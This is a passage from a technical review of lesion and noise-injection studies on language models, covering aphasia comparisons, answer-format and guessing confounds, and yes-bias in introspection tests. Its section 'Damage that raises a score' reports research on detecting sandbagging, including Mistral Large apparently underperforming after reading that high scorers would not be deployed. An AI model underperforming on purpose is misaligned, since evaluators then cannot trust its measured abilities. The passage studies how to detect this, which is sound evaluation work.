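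Roll and colleagues compared targeted damage with random damage of the same size in Gemma, though they zeroed weights instead of adding noise. Zeroing the key matrices cut the average answer length from 27.4 to 2.9, while zeroing as many randomly chosen weights left it at 27.3. Zeroing the gate matrices reduced the length to 1.0, compared with 36.3 for the random control. Answer length therefore depended on which weights were zeroed.

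The symptom test gave a different result. At least one symptom appeared in 80% of the answers after the key lesion and in 83% after its random control. For the gate matrices, the figures were 90% and 97%. The random lesions looked slightly worse on the measure the whole study relies on, partly because the symptom list includes few symptoms that apply to an answer made up of punctuation. This check also did far more damage than one step of the sweep. The lesions covered 3.8 million key weights and 103.5 million gate weights, equal to the size of those matrices across thirteen layers, or half of Gemma's depth.

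A gate matrix in Gemma has 27 times as many weights as a key matrix, so zeroing the same percentage of each removes 27 times as many weights from the gate matrix. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues zeroed 25% of the gate weights in several layers at once, and repetition loops appeared in 41% of the answers, compared with 2% when they did the same to the key weights. This may be because the gate matrices have a special role, or only because they make up more of the model.

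Roll and colleagues also compared the damaged models' answers with 6,000 samples of human language from AphasiaBank, a research archive: 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' answers. Difficulty in finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the models' answers. Repetition loops were more common in the models' answers, at 43.4% compared with 10.9% in the human samples.

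Human symptoms also occur together in ways that the models' symptoms mostly do not. In a smaller set of texts marked by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template of a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did. The profile of key-matrix lesions was still close to that of anomic aphasia, whose main feature is trouble finding words. Their similarity was 0.81, where 1 means the same pattern, but the lesions also had a similarity of 0.70 to people without aphasia. These figures support Roll and colleagues' warning against equating parts of a transformer with areas of the brain.

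### Depth and the kind of error

Symptoms varied with which layers were damaged. Missing function words and very short sentences peaked when the first layer was damaged. Several symptoms of disturbed meaning came mainly from damage to the first half of the model. False starts and errors in word form peaked with damage at about 60% of the model's depth. Roll and colleagues speculate that models may determine meaning and syntax in early layers and handle the mechanics of producing text in later ones.

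It is easy to read too much into the map behind this idea, because it scales each symptom separately, from its lowest rate to its highest. A rare symptom therefore gets as bright a peak as a common one. The phonological symptoms had an average rate of 0.2%, or about 225 of 112,426 answers, spread over all the layers of five models.

Differences in the severity of the damage could also produce such a map. Damaging early layers does the most harm, and a model that can only write "the" will leave out words and produce short sentences whatever the damaged layer normally does. A model has to be mostly working to make a false start. If heavy damage causes one kind of error and light damage another, the type of error will vary with depth even when all the layers do the same job.

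Yang and colleagues added noise to LLaVA and grouped the damaged models by how evenly they spread their probability over the possible next tokens, which is a rough measure of the damage. As the spread became more even, responses went from correct answers to errors of meaning, and finally to invented words and no answer, whether the noise was in early, middle or late layers. They conclude that the layer determines how much damage a given amount of noise does, and that the amount of damage determines which kind of error results.

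### A "semantic layer" in LLaVA

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues nevertheless single out one layer for its function. They had records of 88 people with aphasia naming the 175 pictures over 1,007 sessions. For each picture, they calculated how often the patients gave each type of response. They did the same for the noised model, which made about 37 million attempts, and correlated the two lists. The correlation ρ is 1 if the pictures are in the same order in both lists and near 0 if the lists are unrelated.

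LLaVA works with written text and has no system for speech sounds, so Yang and colleagues predicted that it would resemble the patients in errors that come from choosing the wrong word, but not in errors that depend on sound.

| Response type | Example for "cat" | ρ, all layers together | Layer with the highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | cat | 0.50 | 22 |
| Unrelated word | chair | 0.44 | 15 |
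| No response | | 0.42 | 16 |
| Related in meaning and sound | rat | 0.41 | 21 |
| Nonword close to the target | cag | 0.35 | 39 |
| Related in meaning | dog | 0.32 | 35 |
| Related in sound | mat | 0.11 | 19 |
| Invented word | blorf | 0.08 | 8 |

Yang and colleagues had predicted no alignment for the last two rows, and neither correlation is significant. For correct naming, the correlation peaks at layer 22 with ρ = 0.514. They call this a semantic processing layer because probing studies of other transformers found information about meaning in the middle layers.

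The peak is very flat. The correlation is 0.498 with all layers pooled, and between 0.47 and 0.53 for each of layers 19 to 32. The 95% interval around the peak, from 0.484 to 0.544, covers most of that range, although it reflects only the differences between noise draws. When Yang and colleagues resampled the pictures instead, the interval for the pooled correlation was much wider, from 0.374 to 0.605. These figures don't distinguish layer 22 from its neighbours.

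The other rows do not single out layer 22 either. Within the aligned group, the peaks range from layer 15 to layer 39, and errors of meaning, which should be the best marker of a semantic layer, peak at layer 35. Errors related in sound reach ρ = 0.27 at layer 19, although Yang and colleagues describe them as staying near zero at every depth. In their own table, a correlation of that size over 175 pictures has a p-value of about 0.0003, which is still only about 0.013 after multiplying by 40 to correct for the search over 40 layers. The paper also gives two different figures for the gap between the two groups' confidence bands at layer 22, 0.09 in one paragraph and roughly 0.30 in the next.

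A simpler explanation for the peak in the middle layers is that noise there leaves the widest spread in difficulty across pictures, which a correlation across pictures depends on. Noise in an early layer can wipe out most answers, making almost every picture hard, while noise in a late layer may do so little that most pictures stay easy. Yang and colleagues make a similar point in a supplementary caption, noting that alignment peaks at layers where the damage is neither trivial nor catastrophic. A fair comparison would first adjust the amount of noise in each layer so that overall accuracy is the same.

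Some of the disagreement between LLaVA and the patients comes from the model misreading images, not from language. For example, it almost never named a picture of an iron correctly. Leaving out the 13 pictures on which the model's and patients' error profiles were least similar raises the correlation for correct naming from 0.498 to 0.562, but removing the worst matches would raise almost any correlation.

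A more serious problem appeared when Yang and colleagues ran four smaller models with a second version of their software. Only one or two of the eight response types aligned with the patients, and LLaVA itself did just as badly when they ran it with the new software. The whole argument rests on the alignment of six types, so it depends on some detail of how the program runs the model or handles its answers. The smaller models did reach correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct naming. But these are the best values from a search over roughly 3,000 combinations of layer and dose for each model, and such a search can produce correlations of that size by chance.

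### Targeted lesions against random ones

Wang and colleagues looked for the model components associated with two syndromes, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and ungrammatically but have fairly good comprehension, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained copies of each model further on transcripts from one group or the other, with 313 samples for Broca's and 63 for Wernicke's. At every training step, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would change the loss. They then added up the sizes of these products for each unit. Units with high totals did the most to fit the patients' language.

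In OLMoE, a unit is one of 1,024 experts. Each of the 16 layers has 64 experts, and a router picks eight of them for every token. In OLMo, a unit is a single dimension inside an MLP block. Wang and colleagues damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the units on each list. They either set a unit's output to zero or overwrote its weights with random numbers, which resembles adding enough noise to erase the original weights. As a control, they damaged the same number of randomly chosen units.

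The models were scored on the text-based parts of a clinical test that combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score from 0 to 100. A score above 93.8 counts as normal. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a drop of about one point would put any of them below the normal range. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random ones. When asked how it was, OLMoE with random damage still replied that it was doing well, but with damage to the Broca units it answered only "Yes".

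Wang and colleagues take this as proof that their lists capture clinically relevant units, but the random control is too weak to show that. Training on almost any English text would give high totals to the units that matter for producing English. If most units matter little, a random selection will contain mostly unimportant ones, so disrupting a list of important units will do more harm whether or not the list has anything to do with aphasia. A better control would select units in the same way using transcripts of people without aphasia.

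The comparison between the syndromes has a similar gap. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke units lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca units, and the difference grew towards 2%. In OLMo, the two curves converged. But a faster fall in a combined score shows only a difference in severity. Showing a dissociation would require separate scores for each part of the test, to check whether damaging one set of units harms comprehension more and damaging the other harms fluency more.

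Wang and colleagues also conclude that functions are easier to localise in a mixture-of-experts model. They zeroed units one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on different kinds of grammar. The chosen experts in OLMoE ranked high on particular kinds, such as which nouns a verb requires, while the chosen units in OLMo showed a diffuse pattern that was much the same for both syndromes.

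However, the two models differ in more than their modularity. Two per cent of OLMoE is about 20 large experts, while two per cent of OLMo is a far greater number of tiny units, so we should expect some difference in how scattered the patterns look. Ranks also don't show the size of an effect, and the drop for the top unit may have been ten points or a tenth of a point. An expert also affects only the tokens that the router sends to it, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the apparent locality comes from specialised functions or partly from the routing.

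### Damage that raises a score

Adding noise sometimes improves a model's performance on a test. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this effect to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. They reasoned that a little noise may disrupt whatever makes a model underperform before it disrupts the skill being tested.

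The experiments produced sandbagging in three ways. Some models were instructed to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, meaning they were trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was told to do its best on a set of arithmetic problems, but was allowed to come across a note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed.

Tice and colleagues added noise to the whole model at once, in 100 steps up to a standard deviation of 0.01, with five random draws at each step. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. Across 24 pairings of a model with a question set, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models under normal conditions and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. For Mistral Large it was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note threatened consequences for poor performance. The ratio can exceed 1 for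 normal models because the method keeps the best of about 500 noised copies, some of which will score higher by chance.

A high ratio can come from random guessing rather than the return of a hidden skill. The largest ratio, 10.3, came from Phi-3-medium on multiple-choice school science questions. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that only made the answers random would have more than doubled the score. The arithmetic problems are better evidence because their answers are hard to guess. A password-locked DeepSeek model improved fivefold on them on average, though with a large standard error of 1.7.

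Because the noise was added to every part of the model, these results do not show where the tendency to underperform lies. To look for it with a component sweep, an experimenter could add the same noise to each component of a sandbagging model and a normal one, and search for components where noise raises only the sandbagging model's score. The experimenter would have to check that the improved score is above chance, and retest the components with the largest gains using new questions and new noise.

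Damaging a model can raise its score even when nobody has told it to fail. Roll and colleagues measured how much probability Gemma gave to 100 answers from AphasiaBank. For people without aphasia, the average log-probability per token rose from −11.27 in the intact model to −10.58 after they zeroed the key matrix in layer 10, and to −8.54 after they zeroed the gate matrix there. Judged by this score alone, losing the gate matrix would count as an improvement. They attribute the rise to a shift of probability towards common words such as articles. The low starting point also matters. Spreading probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens would give −12.5, only a little worse than the intact model's score. For the answers of people with aphasia, the intact model scored −12.99, which is worse than an even spread.

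## When the answer format or marking rule creates the difference

The answer format or marking rule can produce a dissociation even when noise has damaged both capabilities equally. Suppose noise in one component lowers a model's score by 20 points on a capitals test and 40 points on an addition test. If the capitals test offers two options per question and the addition test asks the model to write the sum, the model may have lost half of each ability, since it can still get about half the capitals questions right by guessing.

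Wang and Bagci measured how large such effects can be by asking damaged models the same questions in four answer formats. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 16 tasks of 300 questions each. They generated six tasks themselves, including naming capitals, adding two to four numbers and copying a nonsense word, and took the other ten from public benchmarks. They damaged the models in seven ways: adding noise to the weights, zeroing random weights, silencing random MLP neurons, removing random layers, two kinds of pruning (deleting weights that seem unimportant) and one kind of quantization (storing weights with fewer digits). They tested more than 1,100 damaged versions and preregistered most of their tests, fixing the predictions and pass marks in advance.

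The table shows how fragile each of the four formats was. Fragility is n in the formula c ≈ exp(−n · h) from the section on doses. The figures are medians over the four random kinds of damage, with CHOOSE set to 1. Strict scoring requires the right answer in the required form, while content scoring requires only that the right answer is present.

| Format | What the model has to do | Fragility, strict scoring | Fragility, content scoring |
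|---|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | Give the right candidate a higher likelihood than the wrong ones | 1 | 1 |
| ANSWER | Write the answer and nothing else | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| JSON | Write the answer inside a short piece of code | 2.5 | 1.64 |
| TWICE | Write the answer twice, separated by a comma | 8 | 1.93 |

If a task keeps 90% of its score above chance in the CHOOSE format at a given dose, then with strict scoring it keeps 85% (0.9^1.5) in ANSWER, 77% in JSON and 43% in TWICE. An experimenter who tested capitals with CHOOSE and addition with TWICE would therefore see a large dissociation between the two abilities even if they were equally robust.

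The order of the formats was the same in 25 of 26 combinations of a model and a kind of random damage, and in 19 of 21 combinations with pruning or quantization. Format also mattered at least as much as the task. Averaged over all the damage, the share of ability that survived differed by 0.42 between CHOOSE and TWICE, and by 0.33 between the tasks that intact models answered most and least securely.

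Applying Wang and Bagci's results to sweeps is an inference, because they did not damage a model's components one at a time. Six of their seven kinds of damage were spread over the whole model, and the seventh removed between one and 16 layers chosen at random. The arithmetic of guessing is the same for any kind of damage, but the fragility ratios are less certain to carry over. Depending on the block, noise in a single attention block might break templates far more often than noise spread over the whole model, or not at all.

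### The floor set by guessing

A model that has lost all knowledge of a subject still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability κ, its accuracy is

a = s + (1 − s)κ

If damage cuts s from 80% to 40%, the model loses the same amount of knowledge whatever the answer format, but the drop in accuracy depends on the format. If the model has to write its answers and can't guess them, accuracy falls by 40 points, from 80% to 40%. With four options it falls by 30 points, from 85% to 55%, and with two options by 20, from 90% to 70%.

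The chance-corrected score removes this effect:

c = (a − κ)/(a₀ − κ)

Here a is the accuracy after damage and a₀ is the accuracy of the intact model. In all three cases, c is 0.5. With four options, for example, c = (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5.

Correcting for guessing can reverse a published ranking. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) left the weights unchanged and lengthened the input by inserting essays between a problem and the question about it. According to Wang and Bagci's summary, Mistral 7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written answers, and 20.3 points on the four-option exam MMLU. The model started at 70.6% on GSM8K and 53.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It therefore lost 48% of its GSM8K score (34.2/70.6) and 70% of its MMLU score above the guessing rate (20.3/28.8).

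Dividing each loss by the intact score without subtracting chance gives 38% for MMLU and 48% for GSM8K, which is still the wrong order.

The corrected figures don't show that Mistral's maths is more robust than its general knowledge either. Du and colleagues included worked solution steps in their GSM8K problems, which makes them easier than usual. In the other open model they tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the exam score fell more than the maths score even in raw points.

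Correcting for chance also magnifies random error. With 300 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. On a two-option test with an intact score of 70%, the correction divides this by 0.2, which gives an error of 14 points in c. Wang and Bagci therefore excluded any measure with (a₀ − κ)/(1 − κ) below 0.4, which means an intact score below 55% with four options or 70% with two. They would have narrowly excluded Mistral's MMLU score in the example above, which is 0.38 on this scale.

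The right chance level, κ, isn't always clear. When a model has to write the letter of one of four options, κ is 0.25 if the damaged model still guesses among the letters. If the damage makes it write punctuation instead, it can't be right and κ is 0. Wang and Bagci used 0.25 for answers in this format. A different choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 55% when the model chooses by likelihood, and from 80% to 50% when it writes a letter. With κ = 0.25 for both formats, the model keeps 0.55 of its accuracy above κ when choosing by likelihood and 0.45 when writing a letter. With κ = 0 for written letters, the second figure rises to 0.63, and writing a letter looks more robust. An experimenter can decide which κ suits a given component by counting how many of the wrong answers are letters.

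The guessing rate can also be higher than 1/k on a test with k options. If 60% of the answers in a yes/no test are "yes" and the damaged model always writes "yes", it scores 60%. With κ = 0.5 and a score of 85% for the intact model, c is 0.29, although the damaged model no longer distinguishes between the questions.

### The right answer in the wrong form

Strict scoring gives no credit for a correct answer in a broken template. The longer the required text, the more chances the damaged model has to break it. Suppose an answer needs 20 exact tokens, and the model under noise has a 0.98 probability of getting each one right. It gets all 20 right with probability 0.98^20, or 67%. Under the same noise, a one-token answer is correct 98% of the time. If the probability per token falls to 0.95, the 20-token answer is correct 36% of the time and the one-token answer 95%.

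This calculation treats the errors as independent, but they are not, because once a model has begun a familiar template, the remaining symbols are often nearly certain. Counting tokens also failed to predict Wang and Bagci's results. Their JSON template requires more exact symbols than TWICE does, yet TWICE was far more fragile. They preregistered four attempts to explain this by the intact model's confidence in the text it has to write. Three failed and one partly succeeded, and they leave the question open.

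Most errors in TWICE were formatting errors. At intermediate doses, 83% of the errors in that format involved a broken template, compared with 0.2% in ANSWER. Of the outputs with a broken template, 79% still contained the right answer. About two thirds of the outputs that strict scoring marked wrong in TWICE therefore contained the right answer (0.83 × 0.79 ≈ 0.66).

A finer breakdown in the same paper makes this harder to interpret, because it classes 54% of the failures as keeping the template but with wrong parts. Since 54% and 83% total more than 100%, some outputs must fit both descriptions, perhaps mismatched pairs such as "Paris, Rome". Such an output contains the right answer but hardly shows that the model knows which city is the capital. A second comparison is more convincing. When a damaged model failed a question in TWICE, the same model with the same damage answered it correctly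 in ANSWER 69% of the time. The reverse happened in only 1 to 4% of cases.

The problem also arises in function calling, a practical task in which a model writes a request to another program and has to name the function and its inputs in a fixed format. Wang and Bagci tested function calling in four models that they damaged with noise and with pruning. Of the resulting errors, 68.4% were format failures, and 77.4% of those had the right function and inputs. Strict scoring made function calling look 2.3 times as fragile as content scoring did.

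For tasks without listed options, Wang and Bagci score content by accepting the right answer anywhere in the output, which they acknowledge favours the written formats. A damaged model that rambles will sometimes include the right answer by accident. For example, the sum of two two-digit numbers can take 179 values, so a model that writes ten different numbers from that range at random will include the right one 5.6% of the time. If noise in one component makes the model ramble and noise in another makes it output nothing, content scoring will favour the rambling model.

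A template may also interfere with the calculation itself. In an early trial, the intact Mistral 7B got only 25% of simple additions right when it had to write the answer twice, even with content scoring. A test that uses such a template no longer measures addition alone. This may partly explain why, in the table above, JSON and TWICE remained more fragile than ANSWER under content scoring.

Small details of the marking program can have similar effects. In trial runs, Wang and Bagci found that several models added an explanation after a blank line, so they marked only the first non-empty line. They also had to raise the output limit from 16 to 32 tokens because the lower limit cut off long answers. In a sweep, noise in some components may make the model wordier, and a tight limit would cut off those answers, which would then be marked wrong.

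### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many benchmarks calculate how likely the model is to produce each listed answer and take the most likely one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This is easier than writing an answer, because the correct answer only has to be more likely than the few others listed.

Suppose noise leaves a model with these probabilities for the first word after "The capital of France is": 0.30 for "the", 0.20 for "Paris", 0.04 for "Lyon", 0.03 for "Nice" and 0.02 for "Rome". If the model has to choose among the four cities, it chooses Paris. If it has to write the answer, always using the most likely word, it begins with "the" and may never get to Paris. The model can therefore pass the multiple-choice test and fail the written one with the same probabilities.

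Wang and Bagci's content scores, which ignore the template, suggest that writing an answer is still harder than choosing one. On these scores, ANSWER was more fragile than CHOOSE in all eight models, by a median factor of 1.45. This comparison was part of a preregistered test, which passed.

In a companion test, Wang and Bagci repeated the analysis with κ = 0 for all written answers, as in the calculation with the option letters above. The test failed because choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models, and they had required seven. Their other main results held, including the finding that different kinds of damage make tasks fail in a similar order. The choice of κ affects only the nine of the 16 tasks where the model writes an option letter or "yes" or "no". In the other seven, including capitals and addition, the written answers have κ = 0 either way, so those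 tasks would give a cleaner comparison. On the present evidence, choosing is probably more robust than writing, but by a small factor that depends on how one allows for guessing.

The best evidence for single layers comes from Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B one at a time and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. The first used the likelihoods of the answer options, the second used the likelihood of a continuation of the text, and the third let the model write until it reached a final answer.

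With both likelihood methods, the drops in score were concentrated in the earliest layers, and the model could do without most of the others. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The models, the exam and the layer removals were the same, so the difference must come from how the questions were asked and scored. The guessing floor can't explain it. By the formula for a model that guesses when it doesn't know, four options shrink every drop by a quarter, which wouldn't shift the drops to other layers.

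Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the whole depth of the network, and that likelihood scoring underestimates the harm. They may be right, but the middle and deep layers may instead be needed to produce an answer that the marking program can recognize. Distinguishing these explanations would require scoring the outputs on content or counting how many failed outputs contained a usable answer.

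The same problem affects their broader conclusion that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers while reasoning relies on deeper ones. In their retrieval task, the model looks up a stored value. They scored this task by likelihood, and accuracy fell by up to 0.8 without one of the first few layers but hardly at all without a later one. They scored the maths problems of GSM8K on written answers, and Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by more than 0.5 without certain individual layers, such as 6, 23 or 35. The tasks therefore differ in how the model has to answer as well as in what they demand of it.

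Two of their other results suggest that scoring explains part of the contrast. On MathQA, a set of maths problems scored by likelihood, removing early layers again caused the largest drops, though removing middle layers caused some too. On MMLU, which they use to test both knowledge and reasoning, removing deep layers hurt performance only when the model had to write its answer. A fair test of the conclusion would score retrieval and maths in the same way, ideally using both likelihood and written answers. Removing a layer also disrupts the model more than adding a little noise to it, so a noise sweep may show a different pattern across layers.

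### How often scoring has misled published comparisons

Wang and Bagci checked 20 published studies of damaged models for these problems. They noted the answer format, marking rule and guessing rate for each comparison between tasks, and recalculated the losses with chance set to zero where they could. They were able to recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of these, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after the correction or when they compared the tasks within one format.

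Huang, Di and Li's *Not all errors are equal* (2026) tested damage from bit flips, in which a single stored binary digit switches value. The largest raw losses were 5.0 points for writing code and 4.2 points for BoolQ, a yes/no test. GSM8K appeared less affected than BoolQ, and correcting for chance makes that gap much wider. Two-option tests lost 12 to 24% of their score above chance, while GSM8K, which requires a written answer, lost only 3.6%.

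In *Demystifying the resilience of large language model inference* (2025), Sun and colleagues studied hardware faults and reported larger losses on tasks that require writing (3.2%) than on tasks with options (1.65%). But when Wang and Bagci compared results on the same questions, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering withstood the faults better than models that answered directly. Extra text gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong, but it may also let the model recover from a mistake, so we can't predict a format's effect from its length.

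Some differences remain after the correction. In *The unreasonable ineffectiveness of the deeper layers* (2025), Gromov and colleagues removed a fifth of a model's layers. Its GSM8K score fell from 50.0% to 10.6%, but its MMLU score held steady, even when the model had to write out its reasoning, so scoring is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Li and colleagues studied quantization in *Evaluating quantized large language models* (2024). After correction, GSM8K scores still fell more than MMLU scores, but the difference was large only in the 13-billion-parameter model (34% against 17%). It was small in the models with 7 billion parameters (42% against 38%) and 70 billion (14% against 10%).

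Wang and Bagci read some of the audit's values off graphs, with errors of up to three points, and most of the studies it covers damaged whole models or changed their inputs. The audit still gives readers good reason to ask how answer format and guessing affected the scores before accepting any ranking of tasks, including one from a sweep.

### Yes and no

Yes/no questions have a further problem, because noise can change how readily a model says "yes" without changing what it knows. Researchers measure this tendency with the logit difference

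L = log(P(yes)/P(no))

At L = −4, the model outputs "yes" about 2% of the time. Noise often moves L towards zero, where the odds are even. If it moves L to −1, the model outputs "yes" 27% of the time.

This can look like a lost or a gained ability, depending on the questions. The score falls from 98% to 73% if the right answer is always "no", but rises from 2% to 27% if it is always "yes".

Mixing the two kinds of question helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model has to say whether a text contains an error. Intact, it says "yes" to 20% of the texts with errors and to 5% of those without, so its average accuracy is (20 + 95)/2, or 57.5%. With noise in some component, it says "yes" to 60% and 29%, and its average accuracy rises to 65.5%. The noise seems to have improved its judgement, but it may only have made the model readier to say "yes". Psychologists separate the two with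 a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the rate of correct "yes" answers, F the rate of false ones, and z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. In this example d′ is about 0.8 both before and after the noise. (The measure assumes that the model's evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of text.)

The best-studied case of this bias comes from experiments on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models that an experimenter might inject a "thought" into them. On some trials, he added a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activations. When asked whether they noticed anything, Claude models sometimes reported an injected thought and named the concept. Later researchers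 asked whether the injection had just made the models more likely to say "yes".

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked the model whether it had detected an injection, L was −3.96 without one. They then injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths. Measured against that baseline, the model's detection accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer. They repeated the injections with factual questions to which the answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injection at the first layer raised L by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01, so the results can be explained without any ability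 to detect injections.

In their results, injections at the first layer raised L by 1.65 on average across strengths, while injections at layer 20 lowered it by 0.41. A sweep using this kind of yes/no test could therefore make one layer seem to suppress an ability and another seem to support it, even though injections at both layers only shift the answer to every question. The drop at layer 20 also shows that disturbances do not always push a model towards even odds, since that would have raised L.

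The blog post *Introspection or confusion?* describes a similar result in Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) and smaller models. As the injection grew stronger, L rose along similar curves for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". At one intermediate strength, the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. This difference follows from the starting values of L, although it looks like real detection. If L starts at −3 for the first question and −6 for the second, a shift of 4 raises it to 1 and −2, so only the first answer changes. The post concludes that the effect in small models is due to noise. A reader who repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 models reported that the curves separated for some concepts but not others.

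Some abilities still showed up in stricter tests. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which it was. A general shift towards "yes" can't raise the score on this question, and they moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for one position couldn't raise it either. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. In both tests, accuracy was above chance only for injections in the early layers and fell to chance for later ones.

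Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters can detect an injected concept. They injected the concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the question. When the prompt explained how a model might detect such a change, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. For factual questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 points.

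Those factual controls are weaker than they look because they compare probabilities. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in L. If the probability of "yes" for an absurd question starts at 0.001%, the same shift raises it to only 0.08%, well within 0.2 points. The controls therefore can't rule out an equal shift in L on every question. For questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts it rose more than for the question about injections.

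Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have two stronger pieces of evidence. Random vectors of the same length caused almost no shift towards "yes", and the model could often identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best of 24 prompts, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". A bias towards "yes" can't produce this pattern. But the injection may work by making a concept more prominent as the model processes the conversation, without the model representing that someone has interfered with it.

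Researchers disagree about how specific the detection is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts and found no false reports of injection on control trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, summarize Lederman and Mahowald as arguing that models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify the concept. Singh and colleagues added trials that used only the prompt, with no injection, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. So a model that passes a yes/no test may be responding to anything unusual.

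All of these experiments disturbed activations, mostly with vectors chosen to carry a meaning. Weight noise may shift answers differently. In Wang and Bagci's damaged models, yes/no answers drifted towards whichever was more common. When the models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, they chose the most frequent wrong answer 48 to 62% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly. Wang and Bagci did not preregister this analysis, but it suggests that a model with damaged weights defaults to common answers, and that the direction of the bias depends on the questions as well as the component.

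### A double dissociation from scoring alone

Guessing alone raises the score on the same task in every row of a sweep, so it tends to produce single dissociations. Broken templates and response bias can also produce double dissociations, because noise in different components may cause different faults. In the invented sweep below, the model judges false statements about capitals, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", and must answer "no". It must also write its sums in JSON, which a program marks strictly.

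| Component with noise | Capitals, % correct | Addition, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 97 | 92 |
| Attention block, layer 5 | 58 | 90 |
| MLP block, layer 20 | 95 | 41 |

The table has the form of a double dissociation, but the answer format and marking rule could produce it even if layer 5 doesn't recall facts and layer 20 doesn't add numbers. Suppose that noise in layer 5 only makes the model more likely to say "yes", and that noise in layer 20 only makes it leave out the closing bracket of the JSON template. If the test also included true statements about capitals, the model with noise in layer 5 would say "yes" to them more often than it did without noise, and d′ would be unchanged. If the program accepted sums without the bracket, the addition score for layer 20 would return to about 92%.

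## When unequal difficulty creates the difference

An experimenter can use the same format and marking rule for both sets of questions, correct for guessing, and still find a dissociation that isn't due to any particular component. The intact model may get the capitals questions right by a wide margin and the addition questions right by only a narrow one. Noise too weak to change an answer with a wide margin can change one with a narrow margin, so the model fails the addition questions first, whichever component receives the noise.

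### Noise and the answer margin

The answer margin m is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Noise changes this gap by a random amount σξ, where σ is the typical size of the change and ξ is a random draw with the same distribution at every dose. The model still answers correctly if

m + σξ > 0

Suppose each question has two options, every capitals question has a margin of 3, every addition question has a margin of 1, and ξ is normally distributed. The probability of a correct answer is then Φ(m/σ), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m/σ.

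| σ | Capitals (m = 3), % correct | Addition (m = 1), % correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 84 | 16 |
| 2 | 93 | 69 | 24 |
| 4 | 77 | 60 | 17 |
| 8 | 65 | 55 | 10 |

Now suppose that at the same dose, noise in component X gives σ = 1 and noise in component Y gives σ = 2. Noise in X barely affects the capitals score and lowers the addition score by 16 points. Noise in Y lowers capitals by 7 points and addition by 31. Y differs from X only in passing on twice as much noise, perhaps because it is larger or because later layers amplify its errors. A reader of the sweep would probably still conclude that Y serves addition.

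Choosing doses that give σ = 2 for both components removes the difference between X and Y, but the tasks still differ. Both rows of the sweep now show 93% for capitals and 69% for addition, so each looks like a single dissociation. Correcting for chance widens the gap, because the model keeps 87% of its above-chance score on capitals and 38% on addition.

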